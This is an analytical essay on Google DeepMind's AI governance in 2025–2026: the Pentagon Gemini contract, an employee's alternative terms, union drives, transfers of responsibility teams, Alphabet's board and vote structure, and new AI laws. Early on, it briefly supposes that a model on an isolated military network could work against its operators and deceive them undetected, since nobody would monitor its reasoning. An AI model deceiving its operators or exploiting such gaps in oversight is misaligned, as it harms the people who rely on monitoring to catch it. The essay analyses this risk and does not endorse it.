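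The contract also reportedly requires Google to help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks. If the Launch Review forum approves a Gemini model partly because of its filters, and a customer later has them changed, the customer is using a version the forum did not approve, unless someone sends that version back for review.

Google's management defended the arrangement as "a responsible approach to supporting national security" and said it provided access to commercial models through an API on standard industry terms. Turner thinks this is misleading. Google can scan requests sent through an ordinary API for abuse, but he guesses that the military runs Gemini on servers inside its own closed network, because a commander would be unlikely to send classified plans to Google. His guess is plausible because classified networks generally have to be isolated from commercial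 ones.

### No public record of a review

There is no public evidence that the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) or the AGI Safety Council (ASC) considered the contract, or that it went through an AI Principles review. Turner, who spent months looking for someone who could stop the contract, does not mention any such review, though one may have taken place in confidence.

Both councils would have had grounds to review the contract. The RSC evaluates collaborations, and supplying a military with the laboratory's main model is arguably one. The ASC deals with extreme risks, and Turner raises one. He argues that on an isolated military network, nobody with the right training would by default check the model's written reasoning for deception, so a model that worked against its operators would be harder to catch. It would also be close to powerful people and important systems.

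But the contract could easily have gone without review. It involved no new model, so the Launch Review forum had nothing to approve. Google Cloud's deal committee reviewed custom AI projects in 2021, but it is unclear whether the committee still exists or would regard access to Gemini as custom work. When Hassabis and Manyika announced the new Principles, they wrote that Google would consider whether a customer needed "bespoke research and development" or just widely available technology. Google had listed a similar factor in 2018. Considering this makes some sense, since a customer can buy general-purpose technology elsewhere, but it favors sales like this one.

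A reviewer relying on the 2018 text might also have lost. Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone, and Google could have argued that a general model sold for general use was not a weapon. But the old clause would at least have given the reviewer a reason to ask what the military planned to do with the model and to insist on limits. The 2025 text leaves only the comparison of benefits and risks. Turner asks how Google can make that comparison when it does not know what the lawful purposes will be. Reviewers face some of this uncertainty with every general product, but in most cases Google can monitor the product after launch and cut off customers who abuse it.

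One event suggests that reviews of military work still had some effect. On February 11, 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had advanced. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, saw records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. The quoted records do not identify the reviewers, and the review did not necessarily cause the withdrawal. If it did, reviewers could still stop a project with an obvious military purpose a year after Google removed the weapons clause. They would have had much less basis for judging a contract that named no purpose.

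### Turner's counterproposal

Turner used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for terms Google could offer the Pentagon. Its two central standards were that Google's AI would not select and engage targets without appropriate human control over each use of force, and would not turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already specific subjects of an investigation. The terms would still allow missile defense, logistics and most intelligence analysis. If a customer demanded "all lawful use", Google would ask for the legal memoranda behind the intended uses and decline any uses that fell short of its standards.

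He also designed a review body of seven senior employees, whom the chief scientist would appoint. Google Cloud would get two seats. Members would not take part in decisions on their own deals and could delay a contract by ten days at most. The body could only advise, but Google would have to report every override in a yearly document for all its AI employees. To dissolve the body, Google would have to give notice and disclose the body's unresolved findings.

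The design addresses two weaknesses of Google's earlier bodies, since nobody could quietly ignore or abolish this one. Its independence is less convincing, because the body depends entirely on the chief scientist. Turner chose that post because Dean held it. At lunch on March 17, Turner suggested that Dean head the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. By August, Dean had left Google to launch a startup.

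On April 1 Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate it. According to Turner, they read his message and did not reply. When he asked again, one of them sent him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said he would not hear back for months. He told the two senior employees that he would accept a decision not to show it to Hassabis again, as long as someone actually made that decision. They did not answer, and Google signed the contract before the end of April.

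Turner accepts that there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about, and agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. He argues that Google could then have walked away, and complains that nobody with authority evaluated the alternative first. Google does not appear to have commented on the proposal.

He left on June 9, 2026. He knows of one other person who resigned over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Dean's departure came a few months after the signing, but no public information links it to the contract.

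### Trust and governance

Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist still at Google DeepMind when Turner wrote, published an essay called "Trust is not Governance", and Turner writes that it independently reaches the same conclusion as his own. Turner gets there in roughly these steps:

1. DeepMind's founders at first wanted guarantees that did not depend on anyone's goodwill. They obtained a promise against military use in 2014, and later sought a semi-independent board, which Pichai refused.
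2. Hassabis then decided to build trust with Google's leaders instead, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety issue came up.
3. Such a seat is worth something only if it changes decisions when a commitment becomes expensive.
4. The Pentagon contract was the clearest test so far, and it contained no binding concession to the people who had ethical objections.
5. Companies therefore need arrangements that work even if individuals give in, such as binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve. Eventually they need legislation.

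The fourth step is the weakest. Outsiders do not know what the Pentagon first asked for, and Turner concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse. Turner also infers that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that a threat would have led to a better contract. This assumes Google would have given in to Dean despite what had just happened to Anthropic.

Hassabis had already rejected this kind of conclusion in interviews for his biography, *The Infinity Machine*, which Turner quotes. He said that even a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that people who write strict rules years in advance will probably draw the lines in the wrong places.

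Google's history gives him some support, since its 2019 external council ended before it faced a crisis. Turner answers that an executive involved in the decisions faces the same pressure as a board, with worse incentives and no transparency. Hassabis had shares in the company, colleagues he liked and a reputation tied to its success. This seems right to me, but transparency would not have stopped the contract either.

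 It would have left a record of who objected and who overrode them, which is more than employees have now.

Google also argues more broadly that democracies need good AI for their defense and that someone will supply it. Project Maven supports the second claim, because it continued after Google withdrew. The US military has reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Turner replies that helping democracies does not require accepting all their terms, and that Google could have supplied AI for the uses it approved of and refused the rest. The Pentagon had shown through its treatment of Anthropic that it would punish a company for trying this, although a judge later called that treatment illegal retaliation.

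### The union campaign

Some of Turner's former colleagues in London are trying to get a binding arrangement through a union. In April 2026, as reports of a Pentagon deal circulated, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind voted 98 percent in favor of seeking recognition. In early May the CWU wrote to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, giving her ten working days to recognize it and a second union, Unite, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). Google pointed out that employees in general had not voted.

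The campaigners want Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries. Their other demands, as Nolan reported them, bear directly on how Google reviews its work:

- Google should restore its commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.
- It should create an independent body for ethics oversight.
- Individual employees should have the right to refuse to work on a project on moral grounds.

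The first demand would restore the rule that reviewers used to apply. If the rule became part of a collective agreement, Google presumably could not remove it unilaterally, as it did in 2025. The second demand is hard to judge because press reports do not explain who would appoint the body or whether it could block a contract. A right to refuse would let employees avoid work that violates their conscience, but managers could assign that work to someone else unless many people refused at once.

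One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the union might win staff "a seat at the table", perhaps in ethics reviews or even on Alphabet's board. Turner thinks such seats have failed. A union representative, however, would answer to the employees and could call on them to act. The campaigners have discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on major improvements to Gemini.

Employees have less influence than they did in 2018. Current and former staff told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position. In 2024 Google fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military.

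Talks about voluntary recognition failed. On November 12, 2026, the CWU and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. The CWU's John Chadfield said managers had left the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

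Earlier that month, a different union, Prospect, had reached an agreement with Google that lets it talk to the company's employees across the UK (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement does not give Prospect the right to negotiate for them.

On December 1, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that about 1,200 London employees would vote soon. It is unclear whether the committee had formally ordered the ballot by then. If the unions win, Google will have to accept the result and negotiate with them, but it could still reject the demands about ethics.

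## Moving the responsibility teams in 2024 and 2026

Google's reviewers and responsible-AI researchers have changed departments several times. In January 2024 the company split the Responsible Innovation team (RESIN), and in April it moved other responsibility staff from Google Research into Google DeepMind. In August 2026 it told about 90 Google DeepMind employees that they would join Global Affairs, its lobbying and public policy division.

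| Date | Staff | New home | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | RESIN | Office of Compliance and Integrity, in Global Affairs | More centralized governance across all products |
| January 2024 | About 90 percent of RESIN | Trust and Safety, also in Global Affairs | Closer ties with existing trust and safety work |
| April 2024 | Responsible-AI teams from Google Research | Google DeepMind | To be closer to where Google builds its models |
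| September 2026 (planned) | Helen King's team of about 90 | Global Affairs | To bring safety and responsibility teams together |

### Gebru, Mitchell and the center under Marian Croak

Google Research had its own specialists in responsible AI, separate from RESIN. They studied the technology and published papers but did not decide on launches. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led one group of these specialists, the ethical AI team, until both left Google within three months of each other.

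In December 2020 Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her after a dispute over her paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned. Tech Brew's *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reports that many AI researchers took her side. In January 2021 Google announced a language model that was the biggest of its kind so far. That month it also locked Mitchell out of her email, and it fired her on February 19. Mitchell had used a script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru.

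Many employers would object to such a script, whatever its purpose. The dispute with Gebru matters more for Google's reviews because it began with the content of a paper. Her team had no formal say over products, so publishing was one of its main ways to influence them, and Google could block that by refusing to approve its papers. Her subject also concerned Google's executive council, which ruled in 2021 that no large language model should launch without a full AI Principles review.

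The day before it fired Mitchell, Google announced that it was restructuring its AI ethics teams. It put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new center of expertise in responsible AI, according to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A vice president can probably get product executives to listen more easily than a research lead can, but there is no sign that Croak's center had any power over launches.

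Google also told its researchers that it would change how it reviewed papers before publication. The new procedure does not seem to be public, so it is hard to say whether a paper like Gebru's would have passed. Paper review remained compulsory, while most product teams could still skip an ethics review, according to Bloomberg's sources in 2023. In that respect, Google controlled its researchers' writing about AI more strictly than its product teams' releases.

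The 2023 merger with DeepMind then separated these researchers, who stayed in Google Research under James Manyika, from many of the people who built the models. Fortune (2023) reported that Manyika's unit also oversaw privacy, quantum computing, health and climate research, and that he had recently taken on emerging technology projects.

### The end of the Responsible Innovation team

RESIN was growing when it moved to the Office of Compliance and Integrity in 2022. Google called the move "a milestone moment" and said it would centralize governance across all product areas. RESIN included ProFair, which tested products for bias. RESIN's small central team could also draw on 423 volunteers in 98 offices, up from 75 a year earlier, who had trained as AI Principles advisers and helped look for problems with fairness and human rights. They used the fifth of their working time that Google lets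 employees spend on side projects if their managers agree.

In January 2024 Google split up the RESIN team. Jen Gennai, its founder and director, left suddenly that month, as did Sara Tangdall, the lead specialist in AI Principles ethics, who went to Salesforce. About 90 percent of the staff moved to Trust and Safety, the division that combats abuse of Google's services, and 10 percent remained in RESIN, according to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. The team reportedly had about 30 people, so about three would have stayed.

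Google said it wanted to tie the team more closely to its established trust and safety work and to expand its commitment to responsible innovation. This was a reasonable argument, since RESIN had taken part in more than 500 reviews in 2023, about 17 per member, and a larger division could provide more testers. Trust and Safety staff also already knew many of generative AI's problems, such as deepfakes and instructions for making weapons, as forms of abuse on other products.

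However, specialists in abuse usually start with an existing service and ask how people might misuse it. AI Principles reviewers could also ask whether Google should offer the service at all, as they had done with general-purpose facial recognition. A division that works daily on services that have already launched can easily overlook that question.

The split probably changed little in the reviewers' senior leadership. According to Digital Watch, Trust and Safety is part of Global Affairs, which had also housed RESIN, so most of the reviewers stayed in the division that Kent Walker headed. But they lost their separate team and the director who had built it. Employees questioned whether Google could still keep its promises on responsible AI, which Pichai had just put at the top of the company's priorities for 2024.

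It is unclear what the remaining three or so people did. Google has not said publicly who took over RESIN's library of past decisions, or who could now refer a difficult case to the senior executives. It did not have to explain any of this, because no outside rule had required it to have such a team.

### Into the laboratory in April 2024

Three months later, Pichai told employees that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." He also wrote that other responsibility teams had recently joined Trust and Safety, where Google was investing more in testing AI. He probably meant RESIN, though he did not name it. He expected the changes to create clearer accountability at every level.

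His reason for the move was good. A researcher who finds a bias while a model is still in training can ask the developers to change the data or train the model further. Once the model is finished, they often have to choose between adding a filter and delaying the launch. Developers are also more likely to mention an awkward result to a colleague they see every day than to someone in another unit. The 2023 merger had made such contact harder, and the April 2024 move partly restored it.

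The move also transferred the researchers from Manyika, who did not run Google's main AI models, to Demis Hassabis at the laboratory, who did. Pichai announced it in the same memo that put all remaining model-building under Hassabis, so the laboratory gained more models to release and more people whose job was to find problems in them.

After April 2024, Google's responsibility staff were divided roughly the same way as its launches, with people in the laboratory dealing mainly with models and Trust and Safety dealing mainly with the services that used them. This division could have made accountability clearer, as Pichai hoped, provided somebody was also responsible for problems that arose only when a model and a product were combined.

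### The change of leadership in August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up the daily management of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AI to develop medicines. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory as a senior vice president under Pichai, responsible for Gemini, frontier research and tools for outside developers, according to Pichai and Hassabis.

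This was partly a formality. Kavukcuoglu had already overseen model development for more than a year, according to Reuters' *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*. In 2025 Pichai had also made him Google's chief AI architect, to build Gemini into the company's products. Four people told Reuters that some of the lab's other leaders had less influence after that.

The authority to settle disagreements did change. Cai, in *Les coulisses des changements au sein de la direction de Google*, the French version of the Reuters report, adds that Kavukcuoglu will have the last word on major decisions about the laboratory, according to a Google spokesperson. This is unusually direct for Google, which has otherwise said very little about who can overrule its reviewers. Unless there is an exception for safety, the executive who builds Gemini can also decide how to handle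 objections to it, and only Pichai can overrule him.

He took over under pressure to move faster. At a meeting in April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had urged the laboratory's staff to speed up. By August Google had delayed its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, by two months because internal tests showed that it lagged behind competitors in areas such as coding, Reuters reported. This is the best public explanation so far for the delay, and it has nothing to do with safety. Love, Ghaffary and colleagues reported in *Google shifts AI leadership to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* that Google planned to spend as much as $205 billion in 2026 and needed results quickly.

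Power within the laboratory was also shifting toward Google's headquarters in Mountain View. Kavukcuoglu and the head of an important coding project had both moved there from London within the past year. Love and colleagues reported that working on two continents had complicated decisions since the merger. Hassabis stayed in London to concentrate on vision and strategy.

Fortune (2026) reported that London employees were shocked and unsure whether Hassabis had been promoted or demoted. One engineer said some of them wondered whether Google would eventually phase him out. Jeff Dean's departure became public within minutes of the announcement, but a Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

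Hassabis's record does not show that the reviewers had lost a protector who would have sided with them when a decision was expensive. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had worked against some projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue, though his allies at Google rejected the idea that he neglected the business. But he had also defended the removal of the weapons ban from the AI Principles.

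At a meeting the day after the announcement, he and Kavukcuoglu assured staff that their daily work would remain the same. Employees also learned there that some teams would leave the laboratory for other parts of Google. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about these changes.

### King's team goes to Global Affairs

Three weeks later the press identified one of the teams. *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), a short article in an e-commerce newsletter, reported that Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal had seen the internal email announcing the transfer. About 90 people were to move to Global Affairs in early September. DIGITIMES described the move as part of a wider reorganization.

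The team tests Google's models for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also studies how people use chatbots and how the conversations affect them psychologically. Helen King leads it, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), which cites Quartz. In March, Google DeepMind still listed her as a co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC).

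Staff mainly worried that the team would become less independent and that they would find out less about what the Gemini developers were building. Having less information could make it harder to notice dangers in new models, including cybersecurity threats. The whistleblowers' group Blueprint for Free Speech raised the same concerns in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

Drecksler writes that some employees tried to avoid the transfer by asking to join research groups that were staying in the laboratory, and that Google turned them down. They seem to have taken the loss of access seriously, although they may also have thought a famous AI laboratory would be better for their careers than a policy division. Google may have refused because it wanted to keep the team at full strength.

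King tried to reassure them that the team's work would not change and that the team would keep its access to the laboratory, its computing power and its current number of staff. She added that publishing research outside Google would remain important and would have support. Google said that bringing its safety and responsibility teams together would give them more influence over its models and products.

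Employees can check some of these promises more easily than others. They can count colleagues and see whether a request for computing power goes through, but it is harder to tell when access is getting worse. The team may receive every finished model and still hear too late that developers have given an agent new tools or plan to release a version with fewer safeguards. Testers cannot ask for something they do not know about, and in a shared workplace they would often learn of it by chance.

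King's reported promises also deal more with access than with independence. The main exception is support for outside publication. That promise would be stronger if Google had said who may block a paper and why, since the dispute with Gebru was about this.

Little news of the transfer has emerged since August, and Google does not appear to have confirmed that it is complete. The laboratory's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is some evidence that testing continued at full scale, but staff may have run many of the tests before they changed divisions. A problem with access would probably show up later, in a model whose development began after the move.

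### Which staff moved and which stayed

The 2026 transfer looks like a reversal of Pichai's 2024 decision, but it is not clear how many people moved both times. Google has not published a list of the teams in either move. Pichai did not name Croak's center, but it fits his description of "Responsible AI teams in Research", so it probably joined Google DeepMind in April 2024.

DeepMind already had responsibility staff before the researchers from Google Research arrived. King's team of 90 could therefore include people from both groups, as well as people hired since.

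The team's tasks suggest at most a partial overlap with the staff who came from Google Research in 2024. Testing whether models can help with biological weapons grew mainly out of the laboratory's Frontier Safety Framework. Research on how chatbots affect their users has more in common with the older work on fairness and social harm. Anyone who did come from Google Research would now be moving for the second time in about two and a half years, and for the opposite reason.

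Some safety staff clearly stayed, since the refused employees had hoped to join them. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which builds safeguards, and Shane Legg's AGI Safety Council (ASC) were both still part of the laboratory in July 2026, and no public account includes either in the transfer. Lila Ibrahim, the RSC's other co-chair, also remained.

But the ASC may have lost some of its support. In 2024, Google DeepMind sought an operations manager for the council, who would work in a team called Responsible Development & Innovation. If that was King's team, or became part of it, the person who writes the council's analyses may now work in Global Affairs.

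On this evidence, Google mostly kept the people who make models safer near the developers and moved people who judge how dangerous the models are. Separating the two jobs has merit, because someone who designed a safeguard should not be the one to test it. But members of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team have also tested models for dangerous capabilities, so the laboratory can still do some of this work without King's team.

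### Independence from developers, and from lobbyists

The argument for moving the testers out is stronger than the staff's reaction suggests. If they had stayed, they would have worked for Kavukcuoglu, and a tester who wanted to delay a model would have been objecting to their own boss's most important project. Global Affairs does not launch models, and its head is not accountable to Pichai for delays to Gemini.

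The move may also make disagreements more likely to reach Pichai. When King was in the laboratory, Kavukcuoglu could have settled a dispute between her and the Gemini developers, and Pichai might never have heard of it. With King in another division, the two sides have no common superior below Pichai. She could take her case up a separate line of management if the head of Global Affairs supported her.

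That support is the weak point, because part of Global Affairs' job is to persuade governments to adopt rules that suit Google. If King's researchers found that long conversations with Gemini made some lonely users more isolated, legislators who wanted to restrict chatbots would quote the study, and the division's lobbyists would have to answer them. An executive in charge of both groups would have a reason to delay the paper or to prefer a less awkward research question, even if nobody gave an order.

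Yet Global Affairs also handles Google's legal affairs, and lawyers have good reason to want bad news early, because a company is in a poor position in a lawsuit if it released a model that its own testers had called dangerous. So the move could make King's team more effective at giving private warnings but make it harder for the team to publish them. If so, what the team publishes is worth watching, since outsiders will not see the private warnings.

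Google tried something similar with RESIN, which was in Global Affairs when it assessed Bard. Although RESIN was outside the product teams, two of its reviewers had their assessment edited by their director, and the pressure to release the chatbot came from the top of the company. This is only one case, but it is some evidence that moving reviewers out of the laboratory is not enough to make them independent.

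Working close to developers has an equally mixed record. Gebru worked in the research organization that also housed Google Brain, but this did not save her paper. In both cases the staff depended on managers who could alter or reject their work without explaining why to anyone outside.

A team can have both access and independence, as a bank's internal auditors do. King's team could have both if Google turned her assurances into a rule, for example that testers get each new model a fixed number of weeks before release and that no model launches until they have reported. For now, the promised access depends on the cooperation of Kavukcuoglu, who is under more pressure than anyone else at Google to release models quickly.

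The team's influence on launches also depends on whether King or one of her colleagues has a seat on the Launch Review forum. If so, the team can object before a decision, whichever division it belongs to. Otherwise, the forum's members receive only the team's results and can weigh them without anyone from the team present. Google has not said whether the team has a seat, or whether the transfer changed this.

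## Alphabet's board, outside auditors and legal duties

Alphabet's board of directors is the only body above Sundar Pichai, and therefore above every internal council. It oversees AI along with everything else the company does, and the two founders have enough votes to decide who sits on it. Since 2025, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require AI developers to document parts of their internal governance.

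### Ten directors and a new risk committee

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists ten directors and counts seven of them as independent. The other three are Pichai and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University, has been chair since 2018. The board says it regularly discusses AI strategy at full meetings and is ultimately responsible for overseeing the risks.

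Until October 2025, the Audit and Compliance Committee, as Alphabet's *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2025) calls it, did much of the detailed work on risk. Alphabet then split the committee's duties in two. The Audit Committee kept oversight of financial matters and the reliability of the company's infrastructure, while a new Risk and Compliance Committee took over legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including those related to AI "as needed".

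The change followed a shareholder lawsuit. According to SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), a filing by a Canadian investor group, shareholders had accused the directors of allowing anticompetitive conduct in search, advertising and the Google Play store. To settle the case in 2025, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years and reorganize its compliance work. Hennessy's letter to shareholders does not mention the lawsuit. He wrote that the new committee would focus on regulatory and operational risks as they change, and he connected the reform to the board's work on emerging technology.

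The Risk and Compliance Committee is formally empowered to investigate any matter it thinks necessary, with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees, and it can hire outside advisers without asking management. If a director overseeing reviewers edited their assessment, as happened with Bard, the committee could ask for the original. But Alphabet does not say that the committee can delay a launch or that managers must bring launches to it.

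Its members are Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington. The same three directors make up the Audit Committee, and Ferguson chairs both, so the new committee added no directors to the oversight of AI risk. It met once in 2025, when it was less than three months old, while the Audit Committee met 13 times that year.

Alphabet argues that its directors' "unparalleled technical and scientific depth" makes more detailed rules unnecessary, but most of the directors best known for that depth are not on the risk committee. Page, Brin and Pichai could not join because all its members are independent, and Hennessy, a computer scientist, chairs the governance committee instead. Technical questions about a model may therefore have to wait for the full board, where three of the most qualified directors are current or former leaders of the company.

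The board could presumably order Pichai to delay a model or cancel a contract, and it could replace him if he refused. There seems to be no public example of it doing either over AI. SHARE complains that shareholders cannot tell whether the directors knew about the 2025 rewrite of the AI Principles.

### The AGI Futures Council

Some directors also sit with senior managers on the AGI Futures Council, which only advises and has no stated role in launches. Google lists the council's topics as spreading the benefits of AGI widely, technical safety and security, support for scientific "moonshots", and progress toward national and international standards.

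Google does not appear to have published the council's members, when it was created or how often it meets. The February 2026 progress report may be the first public mention of it. Two months later, in a reply to shareholders, Alphabet referred to "various internal committees" that include senior managers and directors. These presumably include the council, but Alphabet did not name it.

Some of the people who give this advice also receive it. A director on the council also votes on the board that receives its recommendations, and an executive on the council may recommend a policy for their own division. This makes the advice easier to carry out. It also lets directors hear about a distant problem before a model is finished and they have to decide quickly.

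The arrangement is weaker as a check on management. Google's 2019 external council had no power either, but its members came from outside the company. The AGI Futures Council has at most a few independent directors, and if they help managers design a strategy, they will find that strategy harder to criticize later. Google's description would also fit a council whose only directors were Page, Brin and Pichai.

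### A proposal to put AI in a committee's charter

In 2020 Alphabet added civil and human rights to the written duties of its audit committee. It removed them in October 2025, when it split the committee. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE) responded on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan with a proposal for the annual meeting of June 5, 2026.

Under the proposal, the board would have given the Audit Committee formal oversight of how Alphabet develops and deploys AI, including risks to human rights. The committee would also have examined whether the company was carrying out its AI policies, and discussed significant matters with the full board.

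SHARE argued that Alphabet had spread responsibility too thinly. In its reply to the proposal, the company said for the first time since the reorganization that AI oversight lay with the full board and its audit, risk and compensation committees. Without a written assignment, shareholders could not be sure that any committee monitored AI systematically, or that AI risks had a defined route to the directors. SHARE cited a survey by the adviser Glass Lewis, which found that 63 percent of companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, had given AI oversight to a specific committee. Microsoft and Meta were among its examples.

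Alphabet replied that broad committee charters work better because AI affects so many kinds of risk, from privacy and competition to child welfare. It said such charters let the committees be "nimble and flexible", and that having the whole board oversee AI strategy made accountability clear.

This has some merit, since directors may pay less attention to a subject once it officially belongs to a committee they are not on. But SHARE's proposal would have kept the other directors involved, with the committee preparing the subject and reporting to them. A flexible duty is also hard to enforce, because it is difficult to show that a committee has neglected something it only has to do "as needed".

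SHARE's case had gaps. SHARE cited a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant secretly recorded conversations, and settled lawsuits that accused Character.AI's chatbots of harming minors. These show that AI can be expensive for Alphabet, but not that a different charter would have led the directors to prevent the harm. SHARE also chose the Audit Committee just after Alphabet had moved compliance to another committee, although the same three people sat on both, so the choice would have made little practical difference.

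### How the founders' shares decide the votes

The proposal got 3.73 percent. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the official count, reports that all ten shareholder proposals failed, and estimates how each would have done without the shares that carry extra votes:

| Proposal | Support | Estimated support without Class B shares |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.10% | 95.9% |
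| Report on the data used for AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Report on data privacy | 6.01% | 18.5% |
| AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.73% | 11.5% |

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Page and Brin own most of Class B, which gives Page 27.4 percent of all votes and Brin 25.3 percent. Together they hold a majority of the votes with about 11 percent of the voting shares. Employees receive their stock in Class C, so staff who object to a military contract cannot use that stock to vote on the matter.

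The founders' share of the votes cast is larger than 52.7 percent because not every shareholder votes. They have about 7.5 billion votes, and shareholders cast about 12.4 billion on each shareholder proposal at the June meeting. At that turnout, a proposal that both founders oppose can get at most about 40 percent, even if every other voter supports it.

Alphabet does not publish votes by class, so the estimates in the table assume that all Class B shareholders voted as the board recommended. That assumption is reasonable, but it could be wrong for some of them.

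Even on these estimates, nearly nine in ten of the remaining votes went against SHARE's proposal or were abstentions. The founders' control meant the proposal could not pass, but it doesn't explain why so few other votes supported it. Many investors may have accepted the board's argument, or wanted to give a new committee more than eight months. They were much more willing to ask for reports on data and misinformation, which would have given them information without changing the directors' duties.

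The analysis also claims that SHARE's proposal "moved the company" before the vote, because Alphabet created the Risk and Compliance Committee. The order of events makes this unlikely, since the committee followed the lawsuit settlement and SHARE's complaint was partly about the charters Alphabet adopted when it created the committee. The low vote may even have set SHARE back. US rules set a 5 percent threshold for resubmitting a proposal after one vote, so Alphabet could probably keep a similar one off the next ballot.

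The data privacy proposal came closest to addressing contracts. Its sponsors wanted a report on how governments might use Google Cloud for surveillance or targeting, and mentioned the Israeli contract, Project Nimbus. Alphabet answered that a "risk council" oversees Google Cloud's data governance and product launches. Alphabet did not say who belongs to the council or whether the council can refuse a customer.

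Page and Brin's votes count in board elections as well as on proposals. Shareholders elect every director each year and can remove one without giving a reason, so the seven directors who are independent of management keep their seats only as long as the founders do not jointly oppose them. An independent director who tried to stop a Gemini launch against the founders' wishes would first have to persuade a majority of the board, and could then lose the seat at the next election.

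Alphabet defends the share structure as protection from short-term pressure. In principle this could help safety, because the founders could support a long delay to a dangerous model even if other investors demanded a release. In April 2026, though, Brin advised the laboratory's staff to speed up.

### What the laws make Google write down

The European Union's rules affect a company's structure the most. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to meet them. Google signed the code, which requires it to keep a written safety and security framework and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model before putting it on the European market. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties, with fines if necessary.

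The code also describes who should be responsible for what. A company meets this part if, among other things, a board committee or another suitably independent body oversees how it manages severe risks. An executive who does not also run research or product development must monitor that work. Koray Kavukcuoglu could hardly fill that role while he runs the laboratory. Moving Helen King's testing team to Global Affairs fits the rule fairly well, though Google gave other reasons for the transfer.

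Google promises under the code not to release a model if its risks are unacceptable. But Google decides whether they are, and the code does not require the overseeing body to approve each launch.

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the company's internal governance practices and how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. No official approves the framework in advance, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the published framework.

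SB 53 also gives employees a way to bring concerns to the board. The company must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger, and it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter. This would not have helped the reviewers who wanted to block Bard, because bad diving advice falls well short of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

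New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and requires much the same documents as SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

None of these rules gives a particular Google council the power to stop a launch, whereas federal rules give review boards in American medicine comparable power. SB 53 could still strengthen an internal body if Google wrote that body's authority into its Frontier Safety Framework. For example, if the Framework stated that no model may launch without the Launch Review forum's approval, releasing one anyway could break California law. The Framework refers instead to an "appropriate governance function", which leaves the attorney general with little to enforce.

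### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with President Trump. Executives of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed too. Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
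2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from both the internal team and the outsiders.

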